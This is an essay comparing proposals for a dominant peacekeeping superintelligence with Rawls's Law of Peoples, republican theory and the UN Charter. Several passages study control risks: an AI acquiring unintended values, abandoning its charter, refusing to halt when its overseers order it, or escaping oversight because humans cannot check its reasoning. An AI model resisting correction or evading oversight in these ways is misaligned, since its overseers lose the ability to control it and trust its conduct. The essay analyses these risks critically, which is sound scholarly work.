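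A watchman that bans war would also complicate bargaining. Today major powers negotiate every dispute knowing that war is the last resort, and this affects what each side can demand. One reader pointed out that without war, something else has to determine what happens when talks fail. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps what they have. In space nobody has anything yet, so the founders might have to settle who gets what before they could agree to build the watchman, even though the proposal was meant to let them postpone that question.

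The claim about short-run safety follows almost directly from the assumptions, because an aligned AI far more capable than any other could presumably keep the peace. A reader doubted that anyone could build an AI with only this aim. In experiments on "emergent misalignment", researchers trained models on a narrow task and found that their behaviour changed much more widely. An AI trained to keep the peace might likewise acquire unrelated values, and governments would then be wrong to treat it as politically neutral.

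The author wants this period of safety to give humanity time for something like a "long reflection", in which it works out its values before making irreversible choices. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, criticises this idea for sounding liberal in the abstract while risking illiberalism in practice. The watchman's ban on early claims to space partly supports the criticism. Somebody has to decide when humanity has reflected enough, and until then the AI would hold back settlers who had already made up their minds.

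The author argues that the watchman would lock in little because its role is limited and it does not decide how to divide up the universe. Unlike an AI that governs, it would let countries form a world government later, provided nobody coerced anyone. But several readers thought the lock-in to worry about was the global monopoly on force itself. The amendment rule partly supports their concern, because if retiring the watchman requires consensus, a single major power that benefits from the arrangement can keep it in place.

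### Two watchmen, many watchmen or none

*A night-watchman ASI* sketches a design for two watchmen, which the United States and China might each build if they could not trust a single system. The Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everybody else, so neither government would have to rely on its rival's AI to restrain its rival. But if China moved against Taiwan, the American watchman would try to stop the invasion, and the Chinese watchman might try to stop the American one. The post leaves open how they would resolve this conflict, and it is hard to see how they could except by agreement or by force. Two watchmen of comparable strength would recreate the balance of power between the states that built them.

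Another reader preferred watchmen with completely separate territories, so that people could move to one whose rules suited them. This design resembles Nozick's framework and depends just as heavily on people being able to leave.

The work could also be divided by subject, with one system guarding against biological threats, another against unsafe AI, and a third negotiating between countries. Or it could be divided like the American government, with one system deciding what the peace requires, another checking that the decision falls within the watchman's remit, and a third carrying it out. Dividing the work protects better against a fault in one system than against a fault they all share, which is likely if the same developers train them in the same way.

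In the weakest variants, no AI is dominant. If countries refused to hand over enough forces, the watchman might rely on diplomacy to prevent wars. If AI progressed gradually and people did not fully trust it, the powers could sign an ordinary treaty that let everyone build stronger systems step by step and let each side check how the other trained its systems. These variants cannot guarantee peace because they do not coerce anyone the way a dominant AI would.

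### The sovereignty layer in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040*. The plan starts from such a treaty and ends with AI in control of the weapons, and the nonprofit presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They trace an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use these to work out how to align stronger ones.

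Once everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, the governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. The American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. But if someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. These AIs work inside each government by refusing orders, whereas the night watchman mostly confronts armies from outside. Each country may give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs bargain with one another over any conflicts.

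In Alexander's summary, other countries become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth they create. He adds that including these countries is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI.

The plan covers space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Alexander, the team moved this material out of the main text because it feared that policymakers would find auctions of galaxies too strange. The supplement suggests that probes sent to other stars might each have to carry a "nightwatchman ASI" to stop the new colony from seizing others' resources. It also discusses torture and slavery, and says that advanced AI may need to think hard about exactly what counts as either.

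The epilogue combines a list of universal rights with permanent property in space, and it lets people sell their claims. Wealthy buyers end up with other people's galaxies, while everyone remains rich by the standards of 2026. An AI that enforced property rights in that world would be neutral among religions and constitutions, but not between rich and poor, since it would protect whatever distribution the early sales produced. Nozick would see no injustice in this if the sales were voluntary, but Rawls would, at least within a single society.

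### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) develops the supplement's passing suggestion into a design. It addresses "galactic anarchy", a future in which settlers leave the solar system and govern themselves without any common authority. A government on Earth can punish a crime after it happens, but news of a conquest might take millions of years to travel between galaxies, and the neighbours would have little reason to commit the resources needed to respond. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months. An enforcer in space would therefore have to be present already and prevent violations instead of punishing them.

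Forethought grants that a star system may be easy to defend, so conquest is not the main danger, but it sees three other kinds of harm that anarchy would allow. Settlers might race for resources and waste many of them on making their probes faster. A reckless colony might destroy everyone else, for example by triggering "vacuum decay", a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. And a cruel colony might create suffering on a vast scale behind defences that kept rescuers out. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. The other two harms need no exotic physics, and Forethought thinks that among billions of galaxies, each drifting culturally from its origins, some colony is bound to commit them.

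The universal code has three rules against these dangers: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. Forethought describes all three harms as ones that a rogue system imposes on the rest of the galactic community. This does not really fit the suffering, because its victims live inside the colony and the rule protects them from their own society. Rawls would use force against his imagined Aztec-like society only after persuasion and sanctions had failed. The nightwatchman would prevent the offence without trying these first, but only if the suffering was on an enormous scale.

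The AI on each probe would enforce the code by keeping a decisive advantage over the colony that grew up around it. It would monitor heavy industry, audit the use of computing power and check any new superintelligence. No probe could leave for another star without a copy of this AI on board, unless the probe was too slow or too simple to be dangerous.

Settlers could also ask the watchman to enforce agreements across great distances. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth devotes resources to something that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and in return Andy runs digital copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl does not find out for two million years. A watchman in Andromeda could check that Andy runs the copies. Forethought tentatively adds that the watchmen could collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research. Nozick's minimal state also enforces contracts, but he rejected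 taxes for public goods.

All this must work with what Forethought calls 100% reliability, meaning that the expected number of failures, across every colony and the whole future, is far below one. Forethought hopes to achieve this with backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. Such a proof would not help if the specification were wrong, and nobody yet knows how to write a specification for "astronomical suffering".

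Legitimate authorities could update the code, for instance after everyone votes to add a new prohibition. The distances that rule out a central police force would also make updates difficult. A vote that included Andromeda would take millions of years, and Forethought notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant settlements off from all messages. Most colonies would live under the code they launched with. Forethought therefore wants to delay the launches until people have thought carefully about what the code should contain.

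Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. The scheme is a lock-in event, and its code could block moral progress if it is too broad or leave loopholes if it is too narrow. If every watchman had the same design, one bug could put all the colonies at risk, but using more designs makes it more likely that one fails and lets a colony go rogue. The surveillance would also violate some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. Forethought replies that surveillance can vary with the danger, strict for anything that might destroy the universe and lax for unpaid taxes, and that colonies would govern themselves in everything the code does not cover.

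The watchmen might eventually switch themselves off. Once settlers have reached every star system they can, and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to the others. Forethought thinks most of the lives that will ever exist may come after that point, so relatively few people would have lived under surveillance. But it admits that switching off would leave nothing to prevent vast suffering inside a colony. An end date therefore suits only the rules that protect colonies from each other, not the rule that protects people from their own colony.

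Forethought supports the idea conditionally, and says it "would probably oppose it" without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce a narrow code and nothing else. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI that provably does this. It would trust no present government with such power, because surveillance built to catch terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought is more cautious than *A night-watchman ASI*, which assumes from the start that the AI is aligned.

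### How Rawlsian are they?

| | *A night-watchman ASI* | *Introducing Plan A* | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Invasion, genocide, engineered pandemics, rival AIs, early claims to space, extortion, lock-in | Coups and unjustified nuclear launches | Violating property rights, destroying the universe, astronomical suffering |
| What it watches | Armies, biological threats, AI training | Chips, data centres and zones of rapid AI-driven growth | Heavy industry, computing, new AIs, departing probes |
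| How it enforces | Warns, then disarms | Refuses orders | Prevents violations through overwhelming local power |
| Who may change it | The major powers, by consensus | Not settled; countries or companies choose their AIs' values | Legitimate authorities, perhaps by a universal vote |
| Whether it ends | If the major powers retire it | No end date | Perhaps, once galaxies can no longer affect one another |

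Like Rawls's Law of Peoples, all three designs oppose aggression and leave societies a good deal of freedom. They differ from it most clearly on basic rights. The night watchman would stop genocide but not slavery, and Forethought's code would allow cruelty on anything less than an astronomical scale. The AI 2040 epilogue and supplement come closest to Rawls, with universal rights and a concern about slavery and torture. None of the designs requires a government to consult its members. A decent people, a benevolent absolutism and a regime that jails a small religious minority could all comply fully.

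The proposals do not include Rawls's duty of assistance, under which well-ordered peoples must help burdened societies whether or not they get anything in return. AI 2040 would share wealth with other countries, but as payment for following the rules. Forethought's optional taxes could help poor colonies, but only if someone decided to spend them that way.

The designs have even less in common with Rawls on equal standing. Forethought's universal vote would count individual persons rather than peoples, as Rawls's cosmopolitan critics would like. AI 2040 makes most countries observers. The night watchman's charter is a bargain among major powers, and one suggestion for filling its gaps is to weight each power by its strength, but Rawls's representatives are not allowed to know how strong their peoples are. A charter could adopt Rawls's list of basic rights by adding a few clauses, but its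 founders would have to give up the advantage that lets them write it in order to treat societies as equals.

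## Does Rawls's argument hold when one power can coerce everyone?

Rawls quickly rejects the idea of putting all peoples under a single power. In §4.1 he follows Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) in thinking that a world government would either be a global despotism or rule a fragile empire, in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their freedom. He then works out principles for a world without such a government, so they do not automatically apply to a world with a dominant AI. Either his reasons for rejecting a supreme power do not apply to the AI, or the principles need new support.

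### Kant's dilemma

In Kant's own version, which Rawls quotes in a note, despotism and anarchy are successive stages more than alternatives. Kant argued that laws lose force as a government spreads over a larger area, so a universal monarchy becomes a "soulless despotism", stifles the seeds of good and then falls into anarchy. He thought even the constant threat of war between separate states was better than this.

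The fall into anarchy depends on the weaknesses of human government. A distant ruler hears of a revolt late, relies on governors with ambitions of their own, and pays for armies with taxes that the provinces resent. An AI that can disable an army wherever it gathers has none of these problems. A thin order also gives societies less to rebel against, since it leaves religion and government to them. Some might still want to be rid of it, but they would probably seldom fight, knowing they could not win. So fragility is a much weaker objection to a dominant AI than to a human world government.

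The AI's durability makes the fear of despotism stronger, since the despotism Kant described eventually came to an end. Even if the enforcer does not now aim to govern, no society could do anything if its aims changed or the people directing it gave it new orders. Whether this makes it a despot depends on what makes a world government despotic, which Rawls does not explain. An enforcer with modest aims is not despotic if despotism means governing oppressively, but it is if despotism means holding power that only one's own will restrains.

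### Is the enforcer a world state?

Rawls uses "world government" to mean a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. Central governments levy taxes, run courts for private disputes and make laws on almost any subject. The AI that disarms an invading army and then leaves does none of this, so by his definition it is not a world government.

Rawls also lets an ideal United Nations take measures against outlaw states, up to military force in grave cases, even over a country's domestic affairs. Audard (2006), in *Peace or Justice?*, reads him as believing that lasting peace depends mainly on legitimate rules and institutions that limit sovereignty impartially, and cannot rest on a balance of power alone. In §5.2 Rawls admits that giving up the world state leaves a gap. One strong expansionist state is enough to keep the cycle of war going, so peoples will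 need new institutions to restrain outlaw states. An enforcer with a charter could seem to be one of these institutions.

Rawls's confederations of peoples and a dominant AI differ mainly in where their force comes from. Rawls calls the confederations "loose" to show that they lack the powers of a federal government. Their soldiers would presumably belong to the members, who could keep them at home if the confederation ordered an unjust intervention. Members would have no such check on a dominant AI with forces of its own. Such an AI would have fewer legal powers than any national government but more physical power than any government has ever had. Rawls's definition of a world government counts only legal powers, so the AI would fall outside it. Kant's fear of despotism would still apply, because it concerns what a ruler can do to people, whatever the law allows.

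Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines an AI of roughly this kind, which he calls a bounded superintelligent authority. It has a limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and national governments keep every power they have not handed over. Humans can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew their approval at regular intervals for it to continue. Rost stipulates that it is not a world government, but he doubts that this would last. Legislatures that saw the AI do its first job better than they could might freely give it a second and a third, until it had most of the powers of a central government.

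### The original position with one more unknown

Rawls's representatives do not know how strong their own people is. Suppose they learn that a dominant AI is possible, but not whether their own people would direct it. They can choose no enforcer, an enforcer that one people directs, or an enforcer that follows a charter and takes orders from no single people.

The representatives would reject an AI enforcer controlled by one people. With about two hundred countries, each representative would have to assume that hers probably did not control it. Control would also be worth little to her, because a people, as Rawls defines it, has no wish to rule others. It would mainly gain security, which a charter might provide as well. A people without control could lose its independence whenever the controlling people changed its mind.

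Rawls permits some unequal roles among peoples, but peoples accept them only once their basic equality is secure. In §4.5, for example, he expects larger peoples to pay larger dues to the Confederation of Peoples. A single guardian is hard to defend as one of these roles, because a people that alone directed the AI could end that equality at any time.

The choice between a charter and no enforcer is harder, because it depends on how many societies will break the rules. Rawls starts by assuming that everyone complies. He remarks that well-ordered peoples would hardly need the principles on human rights and the conduct of war. They would have even less use for an enforcer, so their representatives would not risk their independence for one. Once outlaw states appear, Rawls relies on self-defence. That is enough as long as peoples can defend themselves, but a right of self-defence would give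 very little protection against a regime that could kill millions with an engineered pathogen before anyone noticed.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls's parties face deep uncertainty and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule does not settle whether the representatives of peoples should accept an AI enforcer, because the worst outcome of either choice could end the independence of every people. Without an enforcer, the worst outcome is a catastrophic war, or conquest by whoever first gains dominance. With one, the AI could abandon its charter and nobody could stop it. The representatives would therefore need to know how likely each outcome is.

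The representatives would also have to ask whether a world without an enforcer would last. If dominance is technically possible and nobody prevents it, some government or company may acquire it, leaving them with the single director they had rejected. They could instead agree to ban dominant AIs and set up inspections to enforce the ban. If the inspections would work, this looks like the best choice, since it avoids both a conqueror and an enforcer that nobody could stop. The representatives would accept an enforcer with a charter only if they expected the ban to fail and had strong evidence that the AI would keep to its terms. Their endorsement would be much weaker than the one they give Rawls's eight principles, because it would lapse if either condition no longer held.

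The peoples' representatives would be especially careful about how the principles are worded. In Rawls's version, peoples who disagree about how to interpret a principle, such as what freedom of religion requires, can go on arguing for decades. An enforcer has to act on one interpretation and would apply it everywhere at once. The representatives of decent peoples would worry that the enforcer could abolish their institutions overnight by giving a vague clause a liberal reading. They would want a short list of precise prohibitions, even if they agreed with every principle behind a longer list.

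Some societies, such as benevolent absolutisms, also have no representative in Rawls's original position. They would live permanently under a power whose terms nobody had considered from their point of view.

### Left alone at another's pleasure

A slave with a kind master may spend his days as he likes and never be beaten. Republican philosophers hold that he is still unfree, because he keeps his comforts only as long as his master is willing. They understand freedom as the absence of domination. Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of this view today, says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to respect the interests and opinions of those it affects.

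In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit applied this idea to international affairs. He wanted peoples with representative governments to arrange their relations so that no other state, international body or private organisation dominates them. By this standard, a minimal order could wrong a society even if the AI never interfered with it, because the society would keep its official religion and constitution only as long as the AI allowed it.

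Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes the argument about humanity as a whole. He grants that researchers might build a superintelligence that cares about human welfare, but replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. People would know that they survived only as long as the AI allowed it, so they would have a strong incentive to pander to it and would find it harder to make plans. Governments would have similar incentives. A government unsure how the AI would interpret a clause on religious freedom might drop a law that the charter permits. If enough governments were this cautious, societies would grow more alike without any command from the AI, and the world order would constrain them more than its charter does.

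Rawls's peoples want to recognise one another as equals, and domination also threatens this. Rawls bases this wish on self-respect and separates it from their concern for safety, so a guarantee of peace would not satisfy it. Peoples could still recognise one another as equals under a dominant AI, since all would be equally weak compared with it. But if one people directed the AI, that people's recognition of the others would be a favour it could withdraw.

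Pettit's version protects only some societies, because he thinks only representative states, and not unelected rulers, have a valid claim against domination from outside. *The Domination of States*, a reply to him, argues that anyone who dominates a state, even an unrepresentative one, also dominates its people, because the people lose their fundamental power to constitute their own political order. It concludes that the international order must recognise every state as a member, which goes further than either Pettit or Rawls.

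The first step is convincing, because a population that overthrew its rulers would gain little if an outside power could veto whatever it set up next. But this does not show that every regime deserves membership. A government that is exterminating part of its people is destroying their power to form any political order, and stopping it may be the only way to preserve that power. The argument supports limits on the enforcer that protect a nonliberal society's future choices, but those limits need not require the enforcer to recognise the society's present rulers.

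Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether Sparrow's reasoning would also make the existence of God a bad thing. God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. God's perfect goodness would not change this, since Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Anyone who would be glad for God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

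A committed republican could accept the conclusion about God. The comparison is also weaker for an artificial enforcer, because God is good by definition, while an AI is good only if its developers succeeded in making it so. Luck does show that the objection is partly independent of how well the AI behaves. Someone who would accept a perfectly reliable guardian worries more about the chance of failure than about domination.

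Republicans also have a reason to want an enforcer. Small countries already live at the mercy of large neighbours, and an AI that stopped all invasions would free them from that. Pettit recognises the same problem within a country, where a state strong enough to protect people from private masters may become a master itself. He would keep the state and give citizens control over it.

### What a charter would have to achieve

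A defender of the thin order can give the same answer about the AI. If a charter limits what the AI may do, and societies can challenge its decisions, its power is no longer arbitrary and so does not dominate them. This is a good reply in theory, but several things would have to be true of the AI for it to work in practice.

The limits on a dominant AI would have to hold whether or not it liked them. Sparrow argues that people are still at the mercy of an AI that could harm them, even if it never wishes to. He thinks human freedom would require an AI designed so that it could never want to act against people's interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and wonders whether something with fixed desires would count as an intelligent agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child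 for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents.

Challenges would also have to change what the AI does. According to Sparrow, a free people's government must listen to reason and must also face a check when it fails to convince its citizens, who can ultimately overthrow it. No society could overthrow a dominant AI, so the check would have to be that the AI stops when the authorised human body tells it to, even if it is sure that the body is mistaken. The body would also need to give every society bound by the charter a share of control, because if only the founding powers could halt the AI, they would dominate everyone else through it.

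Rost considers why a superintelligence might accept human correction. It might value human control, or its architecture might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated either at that level of capability. It might also be too weak to resist, but then it would not be dominant. He leaves open the possibility that it would decide to accept human control because doing so helps it keep people's trust. His closest human example is the Roman dictator, an official given nearly unlimited authority for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. But Roman dictators had limited advantages over their fellow citizens and had to live among them afterwards.

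Human constitutions depend on dispositions too, which partly answers a republican who might object that the kind master also has an obedient disposition. A supreme court has no army, and its rulings bind a president only because soldiers and officials are willing to follow them. Citizens are protected because a president who defies the court has to persuade thousands of separate people to help. A single AI has one disposition, perhaps copied into every machine it controls, so one flaw could remove the whole protection at once. To show that the charter offers comparable safety, its defenders would need much stronger evidence about the AI than anyone has about a general or a judge.

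The two requirements also conflict. Sparrow points out that fixing an AI's motives makes its idea of people's interests more likely to drift from their own. But an enforcer whose aims people could change would be only as safe as the procedure for changing them.

### Rules whose enforcer nobody can follow

Rawls holds that peoples must justify their conduct to one another with shared reasons, which he calls "public reason" (§6). A people that proposes a rule must also think it reasonable for the others to accept it. An enforcer that disarmed a country without explaining why would violate this ideal, and one whose explanation nobody could understand might violate it too.

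Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in roughly the same way. He describes two ways this assumption might fail, opacity and incomprehensibility. Opacity means that people cannot see the reasoning, though they could follow it if they did. For example, in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders would reoffend, although its developer kept the method a trade secret. Disclosing the method would have solved that problem. Incomprehensibility means that people could not understand the reasoning even with full access to it. By contrast, a patient reader can follow a judge's difficult 200-page opinion because she and the judge have the same kind of mind.

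Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because restricting it to reasoning people can follow would remove the advantage that made it worth using. This is more plausible for an AI that governs than for one that keeps the peace. A peacekeeping AI is useful because it can disable tanks at a border, and any government can understand why it did so. People can also check conclusions they could not have reached, as a mathematician checks a proof she could not have found.

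Hidden dangers are a harder case. Suppose the AI closes a laboratory because it predicts, after analyzing thousands of experiments, that the laboratory will create a deadly pathogen within a year. Everyone understands the ban on engineered pandemics, but it may be that no one can check the AI's finding that this laboratory is about to break it.

People often accept experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority explains when they should. An authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, but he points out that a superintelligence may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It might also influence the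 measures people use to judge it. The first problem is acute for prevention, because fifty years without a pandemic might mean that the AI had stopped ten of them or that nobody had tried to start one. A good record of stopping visible armies would be some evidence that the AI was honest, but it would not show that it was right about the laboratory.

Rost acknowledges that any such AI might seem bound to fail standards from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions have mixed results under the same standards, and that central banks do fairly well. The standard of explanation, at least, is not limited to democracies, since Rawls applies it to decent peoples too. Rawls's standard is also easier to meet than one that requires every citizen to follow the reasoning, because governments could employ specialists and weaker AI systems that they trusted to examine the enforcer's evidence.

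If even the overseers could not evaluate what the AI had done, the charter would fail along with public reason. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still see the inflation rate and replace the governor. Rost argues that under a superintelligence these checks would fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge what it has done. The country with the closed laboratory could appeal, but the judges would have to rely on the AI's account of the facts.

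A charter could deal with this by letting the AI use force only on evidence that human judges can check. Rost similarly suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. The charter's rule would keep the right of appeal meaningful, but the AI would sometimes have to leave a laboratory open because it was right about the pathogen but could not prove it.

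## What does the UN Charter offer as a model, and where has it failed?

Fifty governments signed the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco in June 1945. It now binds 193 countries, including absolute monarchies, one-party states and liberal democracies. Article 4 opens membership to any "peace-loving" state able and willing to carry out its obligations, regardless of how that state chooses its rulers. The Charter is the closest governments have come to a thin order, and anyone drafting a charter for a dominant AI would probably start from it. But its record is mixed, and only some of its failures come from a lack of force.

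### How the articles fit together

Article 2(1) bases the UN on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Article 2(4) protects that equality by forbidding members to use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". A government that topples its neighbour's rulers by force therefore violates the ban even if it takes no land. But the ban applies only to a state's "international relations", so a government may still fight rebels at home. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state.

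The ban on force has two main exceptions. Under the first, Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". It must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

The other exception is enforcement by the Council. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for provisional measures such as a ceasefire (Article 40), impose sanctions (Article 41) and, if sanctions would not be enough, use force (Article 42). Article 2(7) exempts enforcement from its ban on intervening in a country's domestic affairs, so the Council may intervene once it decides that those affairs threaten the peace.

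The founders meant the Council to have troops on call. Article 43 commits members to supply them under special agreements, but governments never signed any. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to fight, as it did in 1990 when it allowed a US-led coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

Under Article 27(3), these decisions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block them by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is deciding on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. It can also veto its own expulsion, because Article 6 requires the Council to recommend expulsion first.

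The veto is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, but the founders accepted it because the great powers would not have joined without it, and because a vote to use force against one of them could have started another world war. A dominant AI would remove the danger of a world war, since it could disarm a great power as easily as a small one. But the great powers would still have their bargaining power while they were deciding whether to build the AI.

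Article 108 protects the veto from reform. Two-thirds of the UN's members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two-thirds must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The few amendments that have passed, the last of which took effect in 1973, mostly enlarged the Council and another UN body and adjusted the number of votes required. Article 23 still lists the Soviet Union and the "Republic of China" as permanent members, although Russia and the People's Republic of China now hold those seats. *A night-watchman ASI* does not name today's powers in its amendment rule, and the outdated list in Article 23 supports that choice.

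### What happened to conquest after 1945

The political scientist Mark Zacher argued in 2001 that states had come to accept a "territorial integrity norm", a shared rule against using force to change borders. He counted the wars over territory since 1648 and how many of them had moved land from one state to another. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) reprints his figures, and the percentages below are calculated from them.

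| Period | Conflicts over territory | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Conflicts over territory were more frequent after 1945 than in the nineteenth century, though there were also many more states to fight them. But attackers became much less likely to end up with the land.

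Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died about once every three years, and around a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Since then, hardly any state has absorbed another, though North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq tried and failed to annex Kuwait. But powerful states kept replacing foreign governments without changing borders, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Fazal counts some of the occupations that followed American invasions, including those of Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths.

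Researchers disagree about why conquest declined. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit the decline largely to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war. According to a book review on the history site Bunk, they find that wars of conquest occurred every ten months on average from 1816 to 1928, but only every four years in the past seven decades. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* objects that conquest had almost stopped by March 1921, after the Polish-Soviet War, and that counting the quiet years up to 1928 as part of the violent period hides this. The pact can hardly have caused a decline that began seven years before it. It also did not stop Japan, Italy and Germany from going to war for territory in the 1930s.

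Fazal gives more weight to American power. The United States came out of the Second World War much stronger than its allies and saw enforcing the rule against conquest as a way to keep the world stable. Fazal warned in *State Death* that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shifted. Goettlich notes that by 2025 an American president was threatening to take over Canada, Gaza, Greenland and the Panama Canal.

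*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) is the most serious challenge to the idea that a norm ended conquest. It uses more complete data on attempts to seize territory, including failed ones. Attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area, preferably with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hopes that the victim will not fight for it. Altman calls this a *fait accompli*. His book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

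How far conquest has declined therefore depends on whether one counts small seizures. The Economist, using Altman's data, reports that violent bids for territory fell from about one a year to almost none, but that count excludes small islands and unpopulated areas. Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to start a war but have not given up changing borders by force. He sees the decline of conquest as a result of the decline of war, not a cause of it.

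If he is right, an AI that stopped wars but ignored minor incidents would make small seizures safer than they are now. Today a government that takes an island risks a war with its owner. Under a dominant AI, the owner could not retaliate, so the AI would have to reverse even the seizure of an empty reef. Stronger deterrence might not prevent every attempt, because an officer might still gain from a raid that everyone knew would fail. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that those who take land often care less about the land itself than about being seen to take it, and that officers' career ambitions are often the cause.

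Goettlich found that between 1815 and 1914, European states never conquered territory from one another's established colonies, although they were violently subjugating the people who lived there. He calls this an "etiquette of thieves". A rule against conquest can work very well among the powers that agree to it while giving no protection to anyone else, and some proposed AI charters would also be agreements among a few major powers.

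### The gap in enforcement

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, but Russia vetoed it. In early March, 141 countries supported a similar resolution in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. In September, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its claim to have annexed four Ukrainian regions. Fazal points out that Russia could also veto any Council attempt to refer the crime of aggression to the International Criminal Court.

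Like Russia, the United States has used this protection. It has repeatedly vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, including one in September 2025 that all fourteen other members supported. It joined Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January 2026 its forces seized Venezuela's president in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. The Council could not have ordered measures against the United States in either case without American consent.

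But abolishing the veto would not have saved Ukraine. As Fazal notes, a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but nobody did the same to Russia, which is far stronger and has nuclear weapons. She thinks protecting Ukrainian sovereignty is probably not worth a third world war. Most governments seem to have made the same judgement, sending weapons and imposing sanctions without fighting Russia themselves.

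A dominant AI could close this gap, because it could stop Russian tanks without risking a nuclear war. It would close the gap only if its founders gave up their exemptions. The possible exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in *A night-watchman ASI* would work like a veto China had used in advance.

Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, proposes a treaty to address the danger. He calls the Charter "at best a workaround to war" because it permits some armed conflict and does not strongly symbolise peace. His treaty would formally end existing wars and the practice of declaring new ones. It is also meant to prevent a superintelligence from waging war, whether for a state or for itself. But a government willing to violate the Charter could violate this treaty too.

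Draper's historical model is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly for that reason. An AI enforcer with no exemptions would also require governments to give up any veto over their own punishment, so it would need their consent unless someone built it without asking them.

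### The gap in interpretation

The Charter bans aggression without defining it, and the General Assembly did not adopt a definition until 1974. That definition treats the first use of armed force as evidence of aggression but allows the Security Council to decide otherwise based on the circumstances. Its list of examples, which is explicitly incomplete, includes invasion, bombardment, blockade and sending armed bands across a border. It also preserves the right of peoples under colonial rule or "alien domination" to struggle for independence and to receive support. Governments could all accept this text because each could interpret it differently.

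In 2010, at a conference in Kampala, the members of the International Criminal Court agreed that it could prosecute leaders for aggression only if the attack was a "manifest" violation of the Charter in its character, gravity and scale. An enforcer has to decide whether an attack meets that standard while the troops are moving, whereas a court can argue about it for years after the war. The enforcer must also decide whether other kinds of attack count, such as a cyber operation that shuts down a power grid.

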